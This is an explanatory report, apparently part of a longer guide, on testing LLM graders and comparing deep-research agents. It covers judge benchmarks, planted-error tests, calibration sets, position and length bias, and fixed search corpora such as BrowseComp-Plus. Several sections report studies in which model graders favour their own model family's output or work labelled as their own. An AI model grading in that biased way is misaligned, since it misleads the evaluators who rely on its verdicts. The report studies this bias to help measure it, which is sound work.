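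In November 2026, Liu, Zhong and colleagues built *DeepResearch RewardBench*, a test with 331 comparisons: 160 pairs of reports, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. The reports in each set differ in length by no more than 10%, so a grader can't do well just by choosing the longest.

GPT-4.1 picked the better report in 92% of pairs but the best of three in only 60% of sets. Random guessing would score 50% on pairs and 33% on sets of three. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, scored higher on sets of three (91%) than on pairs (82%).

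When graders scored each report separately, their average accuracy on pairs fell by about 25 points, largely because they gave so many reports 80 or 85 out of 100. Showing the grader both reports together is usually a better way to find the stronger one.

Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong verdicts by three graders:

| Type of error | Share | What the grader did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong criteria | 63.5% | Judged on qualities that the hidden rubric doesn't reward |
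| Missing knowledge | 7.7% | Treated a true fact as false |
| Blindness to sourcing | 7.7% | Overlooked missing or fictional references |
| Structure or length | 7.7% | Took headings, tables or length for depth |
| Other | 13.5% | Gave no reasoning |

Two graders made a mistake because they didn't know that the Chinese unit *yi* means 100 million. Two reports on Chinese films gave the box-office takings of *Nezha 2* as 154.46 yi yuan, which is about 15.4 billion yuan, or $2.1 billion. The graders read *yi* as "billion", which made the figure ten times too large, and called it false. They penalised one report for it but didn't object to the same figure in the other.

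Some of the "wrong criteria" errors may be reasonable disagreements. One question asked whether small models learn better through reinforcement learning or by imitating larger models. All three graders preferred a report with recent sources and experimental results. A report that explained why imitation works better scored four points higher on the hidden rubric, which had three separate criteria for that explanation, worth 6 of the 18 points. Merging these into one criterion worth 3 points would cut the lead to one point.

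The answer key also has a deeper problem, which is that model judgements helped decide which sets of reports it included. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini first scored the reports using rubrics from the original benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues kept only the sets where several model scores agreed on the order. Three annotators with PhD-level training then ranked the reports in each set, discussed their differences, and dropped the set if they couldn't reach a consensus. The team also removed sets where the human and model judgements were completely opposed.

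Removing the pairs on which experts and model graders disagree makes graders look better than they are. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 100 pairs and the researchers remove those 30. A new grader that gives the same verdicts as the old ones will score 100% on the rest, although it matches the experts on only 70% of the original set. If models share errors that experts don't make, removing these pairs can hide the evidence.

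Liu and colleagues reply that people checked every label and that neither of the two main labelling models was among the 19 they tested. But GPT-4.1 helped score some of the reports at an early stage, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest average score, comes from the same family as one of the labelling models. GPT-4.1's 92% is therefore its rate of agreement with other models on cases that people found acceptable, and its agreement with independent experts is probably lower. Comparisons between graders are less affected, except when a grader is related to a labelling model.

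### Votes on live questions

*Deep Research Comparator* (2025) uses human votes instead of model-made labels. A user types any question, two anonymous agents research it, and the user picks the better report. In a trial, 17 university students and industry researchers voted on 176 questions. The open-source GPT Researcher came first with a score of 1,135, Perplexity Deep Research second with 1,087, and a simple baseline agent third with 1,000.

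The scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each agent's strength from its wins and losses. If they use the common Elo scale from chess, GPT Researcher's 48-point lead means it would beat Perplexity about 57% of the time. With 176 votes spread over three pairs of agents, that lead could easily be due to chance. Even so, the trial suggests that an open agent can compete with a commercial product on user preference.

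Users could also vote on individual steps while the agents worked. GPT Researcher's reports ranked first, but 75% of the votes on its steps were upvotes, compared with about 90% for the other two agents. The steps it displayed were often abstract or very short. Votes on steps therefore partly measure how well an agent describes its work, which makes them a poor basis for comparing a local system with a product that hides most of its process.

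Several people also judged the same four questions, and on three of them they split evenly between GPT Researcher and the baseline. The trial had no button for a tie, so some of these votes may have been guesses. The released version adds "Tie" and "Both are bad" buttons.

User votes show what users like on questions they care about. But they are weak evidence of accuracy, because most users won't check details such as whether Marrow Bay's final cost was 425 or 398 million euros.

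### Building a small calibration set

Published agreement rates come from other topics, systems and rubrics, so they can't show how well a grader will work on a new comparison. To measure this, an evaluator needs a *calibration set*, a small collection of reports that experts label and the grader then judges. The set can also help correct the grader's scores, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains.

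The experts should make the same judgments as the grader, such as whether a report satisfies each criterion. A reasonable start would be 20 questions, each with one report from the local system and one from the product. With ten criteria per question, each expert would give 400 verdicts. If each report takes 30 minutes, as in Hwang and colleagues' detailed rating task, two experts would need 40 hours in total, which would cost about $1,240 at $31 an hour. Specialist work can take much longer, as in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), where grading one financial report took tens of hours.

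Experts who label the data should know the specific subject. *Thomson* warns that even experienced doctors aren't interchangeable across specialities. In Dorm and Vesterbacka's study, every expert labelled the same questions from four medical fields. Agreement was fairly good on sepsis but poor on immunology, perhaps partly because some experts were working outside their own fields. Evaluators should therefore let experts answer "cannot assess" instead of guessing.

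Experts shouldn't know which system wrote a report or what the grader decided. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators saw the grader's scores and reasons and marked 97.5% of them as "reasonable". That is far above the agreement in most blind studies, probably because accepting a plausible verdict is easier than reaching the same one independently. Dorm and Vesterbacka replaced citations with placeholders, kept the two answers to each question apart, and repeated some answers to check whether the experts were consistent.

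*Thomson* recommends a practice round in which experts label a few reports separately, discuss their differences and revise the instructions before labelling the rest. They should then reconsider only the disputed items. Discussion can raise agreement (from 63% to about 85% in Liu and colleagues' study), but a confident expert may simply persuade the others. The evaluator should therefore keep the original labels and report the agreement rates before and after discussion.

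**Evaluators should choose the questions for experts to label at random, or record how they chose them.** If experts label mostly the questions on which the grader's scores differ most, the estimate corrected with their labels can be imprecise. Dorm and Vesterbacka, who work for Redpine, a company that sells AI agents access to scientific papers, tested whether this access improved answers to 179 questions. By the grader's scores, it raised the share of required facts in the answers by 10.0 percentage points. The experts had labelled only two of the 88 questions on which the grader's scores showed no difference, so each of those two had to represent 44. The corrected estimate was 15.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 33.0.

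**Evaluators should decide in advance how much agreement is enough.** Dorm and Vesterbacka set minimum levels of agreement among the experts before labelling began. They required a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like kappa that works with more than two people) of at least 0.80 on whether an answer stated a fact, but the experts reached only 0.53. Dorm and Vesterbacka therefore didn't declare the grader adequate, even though it matched the majority of experts on 90% of the facts that had a majority, a figure a vendor could easily have advertised alone.

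Even a small set of human-labelled examples is useful. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) used between 20 and 320 of them to adjust graders' verdicts, and the adjusted verdicts consistently beat the raw ones. But a small set leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often a grader agrees with experts. If it matches them on 90 of 100 verdicts, its true agreement rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. With 360 of 400, the range narrows to about 87% to 93%. The real ranges are wider because verdicts on the same report tend to be right or wrong together. For the same reason, checking ten criteria on each of 40 reports is more informative than checking 40 criteria on each of ten reports.

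Extra labels from the grader are no substitute for human labels. *The RAT* (2026) added up to 5,000 grader-labelled examples to 200 human-labelled ones, but the added examples helped little because the grader accepted too many wrong answers.

Evaluators who use the calibration set to choose a grader or improve its prompt should set aside some questions for the final test. Evaluators should also report agreement separately for the local system and the product. An overall rate of 90% could mean 90% on both, or 97% on one and 83% on the other, and in the second case the grader's mistakes could decide which system wins.

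## Controlled experiments on model graders: missed errors and biases

Comparing a grader with experts shows how often they disagree, but rarely why. Controlled experiments are better at finding causes. The evaluator makes two versions of a report that differ in one respect and has the grader judge both. If one version gives Marrow Bay's final cost as 398 million euros instead of the correct 425 million, it should score lower. Changing the order in which the grader reads the versions shouldn't change the verdict.

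### Planted errors

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested 14 graders on 472 pairs of this kind. They took search records and reports from research agents and had a language model plant one error in each, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators then checked that the edited version contained the intended error, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other major problem.

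| What the edit damages | Pairs | Errors planted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | 140 | Repeating an earlier search, overlooking gaps in the results, leaving out evidence, inventing evidence |
| Its use of tools | 132 | Choosing the wrong tool, dropping one of the user's conditions, entering a wrong value, getting irrelevant results, citing the wrong source, stating a fact that no source contains |
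| The final report | 200 | Thin coverage, drifting off topic, wrong citations, missing evidence, false statements, poor writing, contradictions or gaps in logic |

The grader scored each version separately and got credit only if it gave the original a higher score. These are results for six of the graders:

| Grader | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
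| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

None of the 14 graders reached 55% in any group. A tie counts as a miss, as it usually did in LongJudgeBench, so these results don't mean the graders were worse than a coin toss. The clearest example is Qwen3-32B, which got 0% on reasoning. It almost certainly gave both versions the same score nearly every time, because a grader that scored at random would often have put the original ahead by luck.

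The accuracy figures don't separate ties from cases where the grader preferred the damaged version. An evaluator should count the two separately, because ties make a grader less sensitive, while reversed verdicts can make the worse system win.

Some ties are also reasonable. One planted writing error changed "admits" to "admit", and few people would lower a long report's score for that. Other small edits were serious. One swapped two citation numbers, and another replaced "selenate" with "selenite", a different selenium compound. Graders may be better at noticing larger failures, such as a real report on Canada's policy on autonomous weapons that broke down into strings of repeated words. The results mainly show that an overall score is too coarse to register a single error, which is a problem when a local system and a commercial product differ by only a few errors per report.

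Accuracy also varied with the type of error. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 cases where the agent chose the wrong tool, but only 20 of the 54 where it cited the wrong source or stated a fact that no source contained. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on those 54 but caught only 28, so an overall score is a poor substitute for auditing individual claims.

### Grading one passage at a time

Graders noticed more errors when they scored a single step or passage instead of the whole record or report. With a rubric, the results were:

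| Grader | Reasoning: whole record | Reasoning: one step | Reports: whole | Reports: one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

This comparison favours passage-by-passage grading because the grader could look directly at the damaged passage. In a real evaluation, nobody knows where the errors are, so the grader has to score every passage, which costs more and creates more chances for false alarms.

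Whole-report grading worked better for problems that depend on context, such as drifting from the question. It is also the only way to notice some omissions, such as Marrow Bay's court fine. An evaluator can check facts and citations passage by passage, and judge coverage and relevance on the whole report.

For reports, the rubric mattered as much as the size of the passage. Without a rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on single passages was only 23.2%. As in LongJudgeBench, part of the improvement from adding a rubric may come from fewer ties. For reasoning steps, the rubric made almost no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4.

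Pairwise grading in which the model reasoned before answering was the most accurate method and was also among the more expensive. But pairwise grading has an unusual advantage here, because the two versions differ in only one place and the grader can find the error by looking for the difference. Two real reports on Marrow Bay would differ in almost every sentence, so showing them together would probably help less.

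Accuracy fell when the grader had to pick the original from a group that also contained four to seven damaged versions. The drop was largest for search records. A grader used to choose the best report from several runs of a local agent will probably miss the best one fairly often.

### Position

In pairwise grading, a grader may favour a report for its position or a label such as "A", regardless of its content. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured this with graders from four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). The graders compared answers to 194 prompts and saw every pair in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts. They chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

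Random inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain a rate that high. If a grader picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time, whatever the order, it will choose different answers in two comparisons with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 50%.

Gemma's verdicts reversed in 78.8% of pairs. A grader that ignored the content and picked the first answer with probability *q* would reverse its verdict whenever it picked the same position in both orders, which has probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². A *q* of 0.88 gives Gemma's 79%. Qwen's rate was 42.1% and Llama's was 47.3%, which could come from random inconsistency, a weaker position bias or both.

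These are older models judging answers to general chatbot prompts, so a current grader may do much better on research reports. Evaluators can check this by running each comparison twice.

The usual remedy for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders and call the result a tie if the winner changes. This cancels a pure position bias, but it also discards any real preference in the pairs whose winner changed. With Gemma as the grader, only about 21 of every 100 pairs would still have a winner. Grading each report separately avoids position bias, but it produces many ties, as the tests on DeepResearch RewardBench showed.

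### Length and style

A long report may look thorough even if it repeats itself. Length and quality are hard to separate, though, because a longer report can include more useful facts and satisfy more of a rubric's criteria. A controlled test would add a few paragraphs that only restate the report's earlier findings and check that the score doesn't rise.

Such measurements are scarce for research reports. Zhong and colleagues published the average output length of the seven systems they tested on DRACO, Perplexity's rubric benchmark. OpenAI's o3 agent wrote the most, averaging 24,944 tokens, and scored 52.1%. Perplexity's agent had the highest score, 70.5%, and averaged 8,807 tokens. Across all seven systems, the correlation between length and score is about −0.04.

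Length didn't guarantee a high score on DRACO, but this doesn't rule out a length bias. The systems differed in quality, so the grader could have favoured long reports while the better agents happened to write shorter ones. The token counts may also include text that isn't in the final report.

One remedy for length bias is to compare only reports of similar length, as Liu and colleagues did in DeepResearch RewardBench. However, this excludes cases where one system's reports are longer because they contain more information. When comparing a local system with a product, it's more informative to keep all the reports and check whether the winner changes when only pairs of similar length are counted.

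Headings, tables and a confident tone can also affect a grader. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, describe a halo effect in which one stylistic cue raises several scores at once. For example, a neat table might raise a report's score for accuracy as well as clarity. Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 wrong verdicts and found that graders had mistaken structure or length for depth in four of them.

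Evaluators can reduce style effects by putting all reports into one format. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of their graders, rewrite 90 research proposals in a common style. The rewriting model may drop a qualification or change a number, so someone needs to check the facts against the original. A common format can also make one system's reports harder to read, as may have happened to Elicit in Hwang and colleagues' study. Good formatting is useful to readers, so presentation is worth scoring separately, based on the original report.

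### Outdated knowledge

A grader's training data ends at some date. If the council voted against Marrow Bay's second unit after that date, the grader may mark a report that mentions the vote as wrong and prefer an outdated one that describes the unit as still under consideration.

The size of the problem is uncertain. Missing knowledge caused four of the 52 wrong verdicts that Liu and colleagues examined, but that category covers ignorance of any kind, including the misread Chinese unit.

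A planted-error test could isolate the effect of a grader's outdated knowledge. The evaluator would write two versions of each report, one that includes a recent development and one that describes the situation before it, and count how often the grader prefers the outdated version. Half of the developments should date from before the end of the grader's training data and half from after. If the grader makes many more mistakes on the later ones, outdated knowledge is the likely cause.

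The remedy is to give the grader today's date and put the current answer in the rubric, or to attach a source that contains it. A true but recent fact that no criterion covers can still count against a report, especially if the grader also gives an overall impression.

### Preference for related models

Graders may favour their own text or text from other models by the same developer. This bias could decide a comparison, for example if a Claude model grades a product that runs on Claude against a local agent that runs on Qwen.

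The preference is easy to mismeasure. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen graders gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available points, counting a tie as half a point. That could mean that they were biased or that Qwen's answers were good. To separate the two, Awuni and colleagues compared the points that the same answers received from different graders:

| Answers from | Points from same-family graders | Average from the other three families | Difference |
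|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) All four families scored higher with their own graders, by 6.7 points on average. A simpler method, which compares the scores one grader gives its own family and the others, would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero. It would have exaggerated Qwen's bias because Qwen had the strongest answers, and hidden Yi's because Yi had the weakest.

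Graders may prefer answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. A grader model can assign a probability to each token of an answer, and on average these probabilities were about twice as high for same-family answers as for others. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because models from one family might also have similar standards of quality.

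Yang and colleagues tested 20 models with a different method. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first scored every answer from 0 to 10, and answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equally good. Yang and colleagues then measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equally good one in both presentation orders, and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs of other models' answers.

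Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, compared with 42.2%.

Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for style or length, but the subtraction probably removes only part of them. In the baseline, either answer in a pair can be the target, so it mostly reflects how consistently the grader chooses. A model that rates short answers higher and also writes short answers will still seem to favour itself.

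The bias fell by 31.5% on average when the grader picked a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the overall winner.

A grader's bias towards its own model family can be easy to miss. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, June 2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to grade responses from five models, including those three. A chart of the failure rates under each grader showed no strong pattern. But a statistical model of 7,489 verdicts, which allowed for each grader's strictness and each model's quality, found that the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower when the grader and the graded model came from the same family. If unrelated graders rejected 30% of a model's responses, a related one would reject about 23%. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

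*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), also from that month, found no family preference in the grading of answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Two of the models, Sarvam-M and Qwen3, both wrote and graded answers. Neither model's ratings of its own family's answers differed from the other graders' ratings by more than 0.035 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would change a win rate by about one percentage point. This is good evidence that family preference isn't universal, but it covers only two families and one kind of question.

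In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work. The models might favour AI-written text in general rather than just their own, in which case this bias would matter less when both reports come from AI agents.

When the grader and the system are related, the effect on scores differs between models in size and even direction, so the evidence doesn't support a standard correction such as subtracting seven points. Evaluators have to measure the effect for their own grader and reports, preferably by having graders from several model families score the same reports.

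### Author labels and blinding

Chae and colleagues separated the effect of a model's output from the effect of the grader's beliefs about who produced it. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. The same ten models then graded all 300 selections on a 7-point scale. Neither people nor models wrote any of the text for the experiment, so no selection could carry a model's distinctive wording.

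Hiding which model made each selection didn't remove the gaps between graders' scores for their own selections and for others'. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. But almost every grader gave Kimi's selections high scores, which suggests they were good. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders, the average preference for a model's own selections was 0.18 points. It fell to zero when Chae and colleagues left out two graders that gave nearly everything the same scores.

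Graders can have opposite biases that average to zero. When the analysis allowed the preference to differ between graders, it varied widely, which is consistent with the mix of positive and negative results reported by Yang and colleagues.

In a second experiment, the graders scored selections labelled as either their own or another language model's, and half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the grader's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, while the true author made no detectable difference. All ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with blind grading, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's.

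The labels also affected grades for the 90 research proposals. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Evaluators should never tell the grader which system wrote a report. They should also remove product names, distinctive citation marks and tracking tags in web addresses, because any of these can identify the system.

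Hiding a report's source from a grader doesn't remove familiar wording. Awuni and colleagues found that graders favour text from their own model family, and the story experiment doesn't contradict this because it excluded wording by design. A research report contains thousands of words of a model's own prose, which a grader could favour without any label.

### DRACO under three graders

Zhong and colleagues scored the same DRACO reports with graders from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic:

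| System | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Change from Gemini to Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | 50.4% | 75.5% | +5.0 |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.5) | 67.2% | 43.3% | 70.3% | +3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with tools | 59.8% | 42.7% | 70.1% | +10.3 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 37.8% | 61.4% | +2.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% | 31.7% | 49.4% | −2.7 |
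| Claude Opus 4.5 with tools | 46.7% | 31.9% | 58.7% | +12.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 41.9% | 25.3% | 41.7% | −0.2 |

They describe the ranking as stable across graders, but only the top four systems and the last one keep their places. The systems in fifth and sixth place swap depending on the grader, which would decide the result for a buyer choosing between them. OpenAI's o3 agent beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with the Gemini grader and loses by 9.3 with the Claude grader.

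The pattern fits family preference. Switching to an Anthropic grader raised the two Claude models by 10 to 12 points and no other system by more than 5. But several other facts count against that explanation:

- OpenAI's grader didn't favour OpenAI. It put o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost level, and it was harsher on OpenAI's two products than on any other system. They kept about 60% of their Gemini-graded scores, while the others kept 64% to 71%.
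- Perplexity's agent also runs on Claude Opus, yet its scores rose by only 3 to 5 points.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, the grader that helped the Claude models here, had the strongest bias against its own answers in Yang and colleagues' study.

The graders' settings also differed, as Gemini used a low level of reasoning before each verdict and the other two used none. The plain Claude models answered in a different format from the research products, and Sonnet may have been more lenient toward answers in that format, regardless of which model wrote them.

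Experts could settle the question by judging a sample of the criteria on which Gemini and Sonnet disagreed, for both o3's reports and Claude Opus 4.5's. If they found Sonnet too generous only to Claude, family preference would be more likely. If they mostly agreed with Sonnet, the Gemini grader would have been too harsh on Claude.

Anthropic reported a score of 86.4% for Claude Mythos 5 on DRACO with a Claude grader. If that grader raised Mythos 5's score as much as Sonnet raised the scores of the older Claude models in the table, a Gemini grader would have given Mythos 5 about 75%. That would still beat Perplexity's 70.5%, but by about 5 points instead of 16.

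### Mixed panels

A panel of graders from different developers reduces the influence of any one model family. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of all four families with panels in which one grader was related to one of the two candidates. The verdict, including whether to call a tie, differed in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference doesn't explain all of these differences, since changing a panel's members will alter some close verdicts anyway.

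Averaging a panel of model graders doesn't remove errors that they all share. Mukherjee and colleagues tested five graders on everyday questions in eight Indian languages, with three people rating each answer. The average of two graders tracked human ratings better than another person did on whether an answer met checkable requirements. For whether the language was acceptable, the average of even an unlimited number of similar graders would reach a correlation of only about 0.40 with the human ratings, slightly below the 0.43 for another person.

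Weighting graders' votes unequally can improve their agreement with people. For CAREBench, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights that best matched human labels, which were 70% for Claude Opus 4.6, 25% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agreement with people rose from a kappa of 0.50 with equal weights to 0.55. But Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the models being tested, and it did well, so they recalculated the results without it as a grader. It still had a relatively low failure rate. Evaluators should do the same whenever a grader is related to one of the systems being tested.

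A grader from a third model family is the simplest choice for comparing a local agent that runs on Qwen with a product that runs on Claude. A panel could add a Qwen grader and a Claude grader, with each grader's scores reported separately. If the Qwen and Claude graders each give higher scores to the system built on their own family, and the third grader scores the two systems about equally, the evaluator should treat the result as undecided until experts have looked at some of the reports.

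It isn't always clear whether a grader and the system it grades belong to the same model family. Perplexity's system now passes subtasks to more than 20 models, so almost any grader may be related to part of it. A local model can also have been trained on output from another company's model. Awuni and colleagues mention "preference leakage", a related problem in which a grader overlaps with the source of a model's training data. A Qwen-based agent trained on Claude's reports, for example, might benefit from a Claude grader.

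### Testing a grader before using it

An evaluator can run these experiments on a small scale before comparing two systems. For Marrow Bay, the edited copies of a report could include:

| Edit | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|
| Change the final cost from 425 to 398 million euros | Fall |
| Swap the citations for the opening date and the court fine | Fall |
| Delete the court fine | Fall |
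| Say that the council is still considering the second unit | Fall |
| Add a conclusion that repeats earlier findings | Not rise |
| Rewrite a paragraph without changing its facts | Stay the same |
| Turn a table into prose with the same facts | Stay about the same |

The harmless edits are as important as the errors. If the score falls as much after a paraphrase as after a false statement, the grader is reacting to the change in wording, not the falsehood. Some copies should have no edits, to show how much the score varies by chance.

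The test should plant errors in reports from both the agent and the commercial product, because a grader may catch an error in a short, plain report and miss the same error in a long one. If the grader catches fewer of the planted errors in the product's reports, the product will look more accurate than it is.

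## Comparisons with the search environment held fixed

Suppose an evaluator tests a commercial product on the Marrow Bay question in March and a local agent in May. In April, a newspaper publishes an article that gives the plant's cost, its output and the court fine. The local agent finds the article and writes the better report, although it may be the weaker researcher. The later test can also be harder, if a useful page disappears or moves behind a paywall.

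Testing both systems on the same day solves this problem, but each system usually has its own search engine. Search companies don't publish how they rank pages and can change the ranking at any time. If only one system finds the court judgment, the evaluator can't tell whether the other wrote worse queries or had a worse search engine.

Several research teams have therefore replaced the live web with stored pages. Their environments differ in how much of the search they hold fixed.

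### RetroSearch: stored pages in a live ranking

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes RetroSearch, which the start-up FutureSearch built for its 89 research tasks. (Du and colleagues' DeepResearch Bench is a separate benchmark.) For each new task, a program searches for background on the subject, uses the results to generate more searches, and stores the pages it finds. The median number of stored pages ranges from about 10,000 to 111,000, depending on the type of task.

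When an agent searches, RetroSearch does the following:

1. It sends the query to a live service that returns Google results.
2. It looks for each result among the stored pages and in public archives such as Common Crawl.
3. It removes any result that it can't find there.
4. It has Gemini 2.5 Flash write a new snippet for each remaining page from the stored text.
5. It returns the list in Google's usual format.

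The newspaper article from April can't appear in this list if the store and the archives date from March. But the order of the results still comes from Google's live ranking, which Bosse and colleagues acknowledge could influence the agent. If Google stopped returning the court judgment, the agent wouldn't find it by searching, even though RetroSearch had a copy.

The choice of stored pages can also distort the results. If the program did not store the court judgment, every agent would probably fail to find the fine. Leaving out a bad source makes the task easier. Without the builder's press release, which gives a figure of 398 million euros, agents would be more likely to get the plant's final cost right. Bosse and colleagues find it harder to plan for bad sources, because the many paths to wrong answers are harder to predict than the path to a right one.

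### BrowseComp-Plus: a fixed corpus with interchangeable retrievers

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) held the ranking fixed as well as the pages. They gave o3 each question from OpenAI's BrowseComp and its answer, and asked for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then checked the pages, marked the supporting passages and searched for missing evidence, which took more than 400 hours. The final set contains 830 of the original 1,266 questions.

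To add pages that could mislead an agent, the team also had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches and stored the results. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents.

An evaluator can connect any *retriever*, the program that ranks documents for a query. BM25, a classic method, finds documents that share words with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B converts the query and documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the closest matches. In the main tests, the agent received the first 512 tokens of each of the top five documents.

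These are some of the 2025 results, including the no-search scores that Chen, Ma and colleagues added in a later version:

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% | 9.0 |
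| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |

Each column compares models with the same retriever, and each row compares retrievers with the same model. GPT-5 beat o3 when both used the same retriever, but o3 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B beat GPT-5 with BM25 by almost 8 points.

Even when every model uses the same retriever, their ranking can still depend on which retriever it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 when all three used BM25, but lost to both when they used Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Evaluators who compare models this way should therefore test them with at least two retrievers.

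The 60-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B probably came more from differences in searching than in reading. When given all the supporting documents, Qwen3-32B answered 83% of the questions, compared with 93% for GPT-4.1. When it had to find documents itself, Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question.

Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20B model from low to high increased its searches from 1.9 to 23.9 per question and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%. The much larger gpt-oss-120B scored only 24.9% at low effort. If a local agent stops searching early, it makes sense for its developer to try a higher effort setting before paying for a bigger model.

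The scores in the table are out of date, especially for open models. Chen, Faria and colleagues report that DR-Tulu2-4B, which has an eighth of Qwen3-32B's parameters, scores 44.6% on the original BrowseComp. The LiveBrowseComp team measured about 70% on BrowseComp for two larger open models, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the questions and search tools differ, but they are far above 10%.

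A model that can answer from memory still has an advantage when the corpus is fixed. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions without searching, and Chen, Ma and colleagues suspect that OpenAI may have trained it and o3 on BrowseComp. They also acknowledge that using o3 to propose the supporting pages may have biased the corpus towards pages that o3 finds easily.

Another concern is that a corpus of 100,000 documents is far smaller than the web. The team added FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, which made the corpus almost 100 times larger. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25, so Qwen3-Embedding-8B's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. The team tested the larger corpus only with Qwen3-32B and another weak agent, neither of which searched much, so the effect on a strong agent is unknown.

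### DeepResearchGym: a public search engine that doesn't change

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers a search service over two much larger collections, one of about 87 million popular English pages from 2022 and the other of more than 180 million documents from late 2024. The service keeps its rankings stable, so an evaluator can repeat a search months later and get the same results. It can also return the stored text of a page that an agent cites. A claim audit can therefore check the text the agent saw, even if the live page has changed.

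Collections of this size suit open-ended questions because nobody has to predict which pages each question will need. But they go out of date; for example, neither collection could contain a report of Marrow Bay's 2025 council vote, so an agent that mentioned the vote would be relying on its model's memory.

| Environment | What it holds fixed | What an evaluator can compare |
|---|---|---|
| RetroSearch | The text of the pages, but not their ranking | Models or scaffolds, including on different dates |
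| BrowseComp-Plus | The pages, and their ranking by each retriever | Models with one retriever, or retrievers with one model |
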